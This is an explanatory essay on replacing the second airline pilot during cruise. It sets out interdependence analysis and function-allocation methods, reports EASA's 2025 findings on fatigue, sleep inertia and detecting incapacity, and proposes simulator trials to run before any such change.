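- *Cross-checking.* Each pilot checks the other's entries and decisions.
- *Sharing the workload.* When something breaks, one pilot can fly while the other deals with the fault.
- *Noticing incapacity.* A pilot may see that a colleague is sweating or making illogical inputs, and can ask a question to find out more.
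- *Giving relief.* One pilot can go to the toilet while the other flies. European guidance also allows a pilot to nap for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly.

A designer who considered only the task work would find the second pilot easy to replace in cruise, when the autopilot does most of the flying.

### Who can do the work and who can help

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, developed a method called interdependence analysis for people who build robots. Unlike Fitts's list, it also considers how others could help whoever does the work. It goes roughly like this:

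1. Divide the job into small pieces and list the knowledge, skills and resources that each piece requires.
2. List the possible arrangements. Each has one performer for the piece and one or more possible helpers.
3. Rate the performer, who may be able to do the piece reliably, unreliably, only in part or not at all.
4. Rate each helper. A helper may be unable to contribute, may make the work faster or more reliable, or may be essential.
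5. For each kind of help worth keeping, specify what the parties must be able to observe, predict and direct.
6. Choose equipment and procedures that meet these needs, then repeat the analysis, because each choice can remove some other kind of help.

Johnson and colleagues call interdependence "hard" if the work can't be done without help and "soft" if help only makes the work better. Most of the help a second pilot gives during cruise is soft. Soft interdependence is easy to overlook because on an ordinary day the work gets done without it.

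The researchers used the method in a 2013 competition in which teams remotely controlled a simulated humanoid robot. They tried to automate one task, picking up a hose, by recording a successful sequence of movements and replaying it. The robot couldn't tell whether it had grasped the hose, and the replay gave the operator no chance to check. After many failures, the researchers let the operator pause the sequence and change or skip a step. In five attempts at the hose task during the competition, the team ran about 50 recorded sequences, half of which needed some intervention. Eight sequences still failed, but the team recovered every time.

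The team won with 52 points, 13 more than the runner-up. This is encouraging, but the method's inventors competed themselves, and nobody entered the same robot without using the method. Johnson and colleagues say their table indicated what could go wrong with the replay, yet they changed the design only after the replay had failed repeatedly.

In the competition, the operator gave 99% of the commands to the robot's arms through a convenient new control and 1% through an older one, but three of the five attempts would have failed without the older control. How often people use a kind of help is therefore a poor guide to how much depends on it. Similarly, a second pilot may be worth having even if they correct a serious mistake only once in several years.

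### The work of supervising the replacement

Systems engineers often use diagrams of who does what, and many of these let an engineer replace a person with a machine and leave everything else unchanged. *Detecting Occurrences of the “Substitution Myth”* (2016) offers a template that corrects this. Whenever work moves from a person to a machine, the template adds the work of making sure the machine is operating properly. The paper applies the template to military systems, including one that protects against electronic attack.

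Suppose a camera replaces the second pilot in watching for signs of drowsiness. Under the template, someone has to supervise the camera, which might work poorly when the pilot wears sunglasses. The pilot can test it before the colleague goes to sleep, but can't check it after falling ill. A second device could check the first, but it would need supervision too. The chain of supervision has to end either with a person who is awake and able to act or with a failure that the aircraft can survive.

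### Measuring an arrangement

*Modeling Human-Automation Function Allocation* similarly argues that dividing task work among people and machines creates teamwork, the new work of coordinating them. It adds that many important features of an arrangement appear only in a detailed simulation or in real operations. A companion paper by Pritchett, Kim and Feigh, *Measuring human-automation function allocation*, proposes measures for eight issues, including workload and the stability of the work environment. Designers can calculate these measures from a computer model before building anything, then repeat them in a realistic simulator or in operation.

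An invented example shows why a measure of workload has to take account of timing. Suppose a pilot flies alone for 150 minutes and has 15 minutes of routine work, spread evenly. A fault then adds 14 minutes of work that someone must finish within 10 minutes. All this work fills only 19% of the 150 minutes, but in the 10 minutes after the fault the pilot has 15 minutes of work to do, including 1 minute of routine work. Two pilots would have 20 minutes between them, which is enough if they don't need much time to coordinate.

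*A Network-Based Framework for Modeling and Analyzing Human–Robot Coordination Strategies* (2025) presents simulation software for the same purpose. Designers can use it to explore how people and robots might coordinate over time before paying for a prototype. The few earlier methods for this stage of design were qualitative or static, so they would not have shown a peak like the one in the example.

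### What the analysis predicts

Applied to the second pilot in cruise, the methods give something like this:

| Contribution | Possible replacement | What the replacement needs | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task work | The remaining pilot, with more automation | Displays that show what the automation is doing | When several things happen at once |
| Cross-checking | Software for predictable entries, and the pilot's own second look for the rest | Information about what the pilot intends, and a way to object | Unusual decisions |
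| Sharing the workload | Automation, then the resting pilot | A way to detect overload early, and a quick briefing | While the resting pilot is still waking up |
| Noticing incapacity | Sensors, or visits by cabin crew | A view of subtle changes, and a way to keep the aircraft safe | Partial or gradual incapacity |
| Giving relief | The resting pilot | A predictable time at which relief will come | Any need that can't wait |

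Ordinary cruise flight should go about as well with one pilot as with two. Flights should go worse with one pilot after a mistake, an illness or a fault, especially in the first half hour, before the resting pilot is fit to help. Briefing each other before and after each rest should also add to the pilots' work.

If one pilot flies the whole flight, no second pilot is resting on board to take over. The aircraft would have to be able to choose an airport and land by itself, or someone on the ground would have to fly it.

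### The European study of cruise flight

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of both versions and published the results in June 2025. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) examined the cruise version in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. They compared one pilot with two in scenarios ranging from routine radio calls to smoke, fuel leaks and hijacking. They drew on published research, industry interviews, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. The first experiment, in an Airbus A320 simulator, studied fatigue, boredom and sleep inertia, the grogginess people feel after waking. The second, in an A350 simulator, covered normal flight and failures.

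In the A320 experiment, pilots flying alone rated their workload as comfortable or lower, as predicted for ordinary flight. But they were also bored, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. A list of the second pilot's duties could easily miss this, because nobody assigns pilots the job of keeping each other awake by talking. The experiment doesn't establish how much of the fatigue came from being alone, though, and Rutten and colleagues found no good evidence on this in earlier research.

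The other results mostly concern the weak points in the table:

- *Cross-checking.* During a medical emergency in the cabin, one pilot flying alone made a mistake in choosing an airport to divert to. The crew corrected it after the resting pilot returned and they went through the decision together.
- *Sharing the workload.* A complex failure gave some pilots a high workload, though this varied a good deal between crews. In the medical emergency, pilots who woke their colleague early had less to do at once than those who waited.
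- *Giving relief.* Healthy pilots go a little over two hours on average between toilet breaks, which is less than the 150 minutes that the experiments allowed for a rest period. The pilot at the controls can't leave the seat until the other has recovered from sleep.
- *Handing over.* Crews found it hard to work as a team again after an interrupted rest. They had no special briefing procedure, so a good one might help.

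Published research suggests that sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes. The A320 experiment found no effect of sleep inertia on crew performance, and crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as in normal flight. But the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, so the experiment didn't test the harder case of a fire that starts while that pilot is asleep. The experiment also had few participants.

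A sudden loss of cabin pressure would leave even less time. At 35,000 feet, people typically stay alert enough to act for only 15 to 30 seconds. In that time, the resting pilot would have to wake up, realise what is happening and put on a mask.

### Detecting that a pilot is unwell

An older simulator study that Rutten and colleagues cite found that pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice subtle incapacity in a colleague. Manufacturers plan to install systems that monitor the pilot, but Rutten and colleagues found none that could detect every form of incapacity. For example, a system that looks for illogical inputs has few inputs to check in cruise, when a healthy pilot may do nothing for long periods.

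A member of the cabin crew could instead visit every 15 minutes. If the pilot falls ill at a random moment, the next visit is 7.5 minutes away on average. Matching the 90 seconds would require a visit every three minutes, even if the visitor always recognised the problem immediately. Cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

Complete incapacity is rare, but milder forms may be fairly common. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, use survey answers from more than 4,000 pilots, who had noticed subtle incapacity in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. At that rate, it would occur in about one of every 200 two-and-a-half-hour periods that a pilot spends alone. The survey didn't define "subtle", and the answers probably include pilots who were just very tired. This hardly matters for the analysis, since an exhausted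 pilot also needs someone to notice.

The same report gives American figures for the 1980s. Pilots became incapacitated 51 times on scheduled airline flights, and each time the other pilot landed safely. On charter flights and similar operations there were 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on aircraft with a single pilot. The comparison shows how valuable a second pilot was then, but it is less informative about a future airliner that can land itself, which those small aircraft could not do.

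### One pilot for the whole flight

People already fly some small jets and propeller aircraft alone, with up to 19 passengers. Extending this to today's airliners without changing them would not give equal safety, according to the report on whole flights, because regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft. The report considers three other ways to replace the second pilot:

- *Someone else on board*, such as a flight attendant trained to land in an emergency. This person would have to be on every flight and keep in practice.
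- *Automation.* Because illness during take-off or landing leaves almost no time, detection would have to be nearly instantaneous, and the aircraft would then have to complete or abandon the take-off, or land, by itself.
- *A pilot on the ground.* One ground pilot per aircraft would save nothing, so each would probably supervise several. The link to the aircraft would have to be secure and reliable, and the ground pilot would have to go from boredom to an emergency without warning.

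This agrees with the prediction that the aircraft would need to be almost fully autonomous. The remaining pilot would then mainly monitor it and make decisions in unforeseen situations, which is close to the job that Bainbridge thought people would do badly. In the arrangement with a ground pilot, many aircraft could also need help at once if a storm closed a large airport, the same weakness that affected Waymo's remote advisers during the San Francisco power cut.

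### Equal safety not demonstrated

EASA concluded that, with today's cockpits and within the limits of the research, it "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" that cruising with one pilot is as safe as cruising with two. The main reasons were fatigue, sleep inertia, the loss of cross-checks, pilots' physical needs, and the difficulty of detecting incapacity.

This doesn't prove that flying alone in cruise is more dangerous. The experiments were too small to measure a difference in the rate of rare accidents, and some of them found no difference in performance. Manufacturers also hadn't given the researchers details of their planned systems, so nobody could estimate how well those systems would replace the second pilot. A better cockpit could change the result. But the regulator can refuse permission without proof of danger, because the proposal itself required safety to be at least equal,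 and its supporters have to show that it is.

The study gives interdependence analysis only limited support. Its main concerns match the weak points in the table, but anyone who fills in such a table now may already know what the study found. Airlines also had decades of experience with two-pilot crews, and an expert could have listed most of these problems without a formal method. A stronger test would be to publish the table before the experiments, then count the problems it predicted correctly, those it missed and those it predicted that never appeared.

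### The manufacturers and the pilots

Manufacturers argue that cockpits are automated enough for one pilot to manage long stretches of cruise, given better systems, new procedures and training. Some aircraft can already descend automatically when the cabin loses pressure, and some small ones can land themselves if the pilot can't. The report on whole flights lists the aims Airbus set out in 2022 for single-pilot cruise, which include managing incapacity and drowsiness, reducing workload, giving more help with failures, limiting errors and allowing a safe toilet break. These aims cover most of what the second pilot contributes, so Airbus had evidently considered more than the task work. But the aims aren't evidence that the systems would work, and the manufacturers hadn't explained how they would achieve them.

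Resting in a bed might also leave pilots fresher than napping in a seat, though the study couldn't say whether it would.

Pilots who answered the survey worried about loneliness, boredom and fatigue during long, monotonous flights. They also feared that one person could not cope with take-off, landing or an emergency. The concern about take-off and landing applies only to flying alone for the whole flight, because the cruise version keeps two pilots at the controls for both. The concern about emergencies applies to both versions. The American pilots' union ALPA warned against single-pilot flying in a 2019 paper, *The dangers of single-pilot operations*.

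Ferraiuolo (2025), in *Final report on stakeholder engagement*, records that the European and international pilots' associations joined the study's advisory group, along with Airbus, Embraer and Dassault. Public criticism grew during the project, particularly from professional associations and unions, and the researchers largely replaced publicity with meetings with these groups. Airlines and pilots both have an interest in the outcome, since fewer pilots per flight could mean lower costs for airlines and fewer jobs for pilots. This is a good reason to settle the matter with experiments whose results could go against either side.

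After the study, EASA shifted its rule-making to new cockpit technology for two-pilot crews. Gilbert reported the change as a pause in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*. EASA thinks a "smart cockpit" might make new arrangements possible in the longer term. Such a cockpit would reduce the pilots' workload, monitor their performance, alertness and capacity to fly, and protect against security threats. These functions would first have to be shown to be beneficial in normal two-pilot flying.

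It is sensible to introduce the monitoring system before removing the second pilot, because that pilot is there if the technology fails. The airline can also record and compare what the system detects and what the second pilot notices. But success with two pilots wouldn't show that the system can replace one of them, because the second pilot may be making up for its faults without anyone noticing.

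### Tests to run before the change

The analysis suggests where trials are most likely to find trouble. For the cruise version, they should include at least these:

- *Failures while the other pilot is asleep.* The autopilot disconnects, or the cabin loses pressure, when the resting pilot is in bed and neither pilot expects it.
- *Failures of the replacement itself.* The monitoring system stays silent while the pilot at the controls, on the researchers' instructions, pretends to be ill. In another trial, it raises a false alarm during a real fault.
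- *Planted errors.* Researchers give pilots a wrong route or misleading weather information and compare how many errors they catch alone, with software and with a colleague.
- *Long, dull flights at night.* Nothing happens for two hours, and then something does.

The nuclear simulator study of degrees of automation drew criticism because it lacked trials in which the automation itself failed.

These trials need many crews. Suppose a second pilot catches 80% of planted errors and a pilot alone catches 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 80 independent errors in each arrangement. With ten in each, they would probably find no significant difference and might wrongly conclude that the second pilot adds nothing. They should also decide in advance which result would count against the change.

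### What people will do differently

Jamieson and Skraaning recall a 1985 complaint that function allocation methods assumed plentiful data on human performance under the exact conditions of the new design. Such data can't exist for a job that nobody has done yet, except for what researchers can collect in a simulator. Even there, pilots who have known a procedure for a day may not use it as they would after a year.

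In the A350 experiment, most participants had difficulty following the procedure, which kept the resting pilot out of decisions for a fixed time after waking. Several said a fixed time was unrealistic, particularly if the pilot who had just woken was the captain. Rutten and colleagues expect poor compliance in a real emergency, and note that people who have just woken tend to overestimate how well they can perform.

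Other habits might take longer to appear. A considerate pilot may put off waking a tired colleague for what looks like a small problem, although the pilots in the experiment who called for help early had an easier time. If most alarms from the monitoring system are false, pilots may find a way to keep it quiet. An analyst can guess at such habits but can't know which will become common, so an airline that made the change would have to start with a few flights, record how crews actually work and be ready to go back to two pilots.

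The airline may adapt too. Rutten and colleagues expected no savings from the cruise version because they assumed the limits on pilots' working hours would stay the same. But airlines like the idea largely because two pilots who can sleep in turn could fly longer routes without a third. If regulators later raised the limits to allow this, pilots would start their time alone more tired than the pilots in the trials, and the airline would need to repeat the trials.
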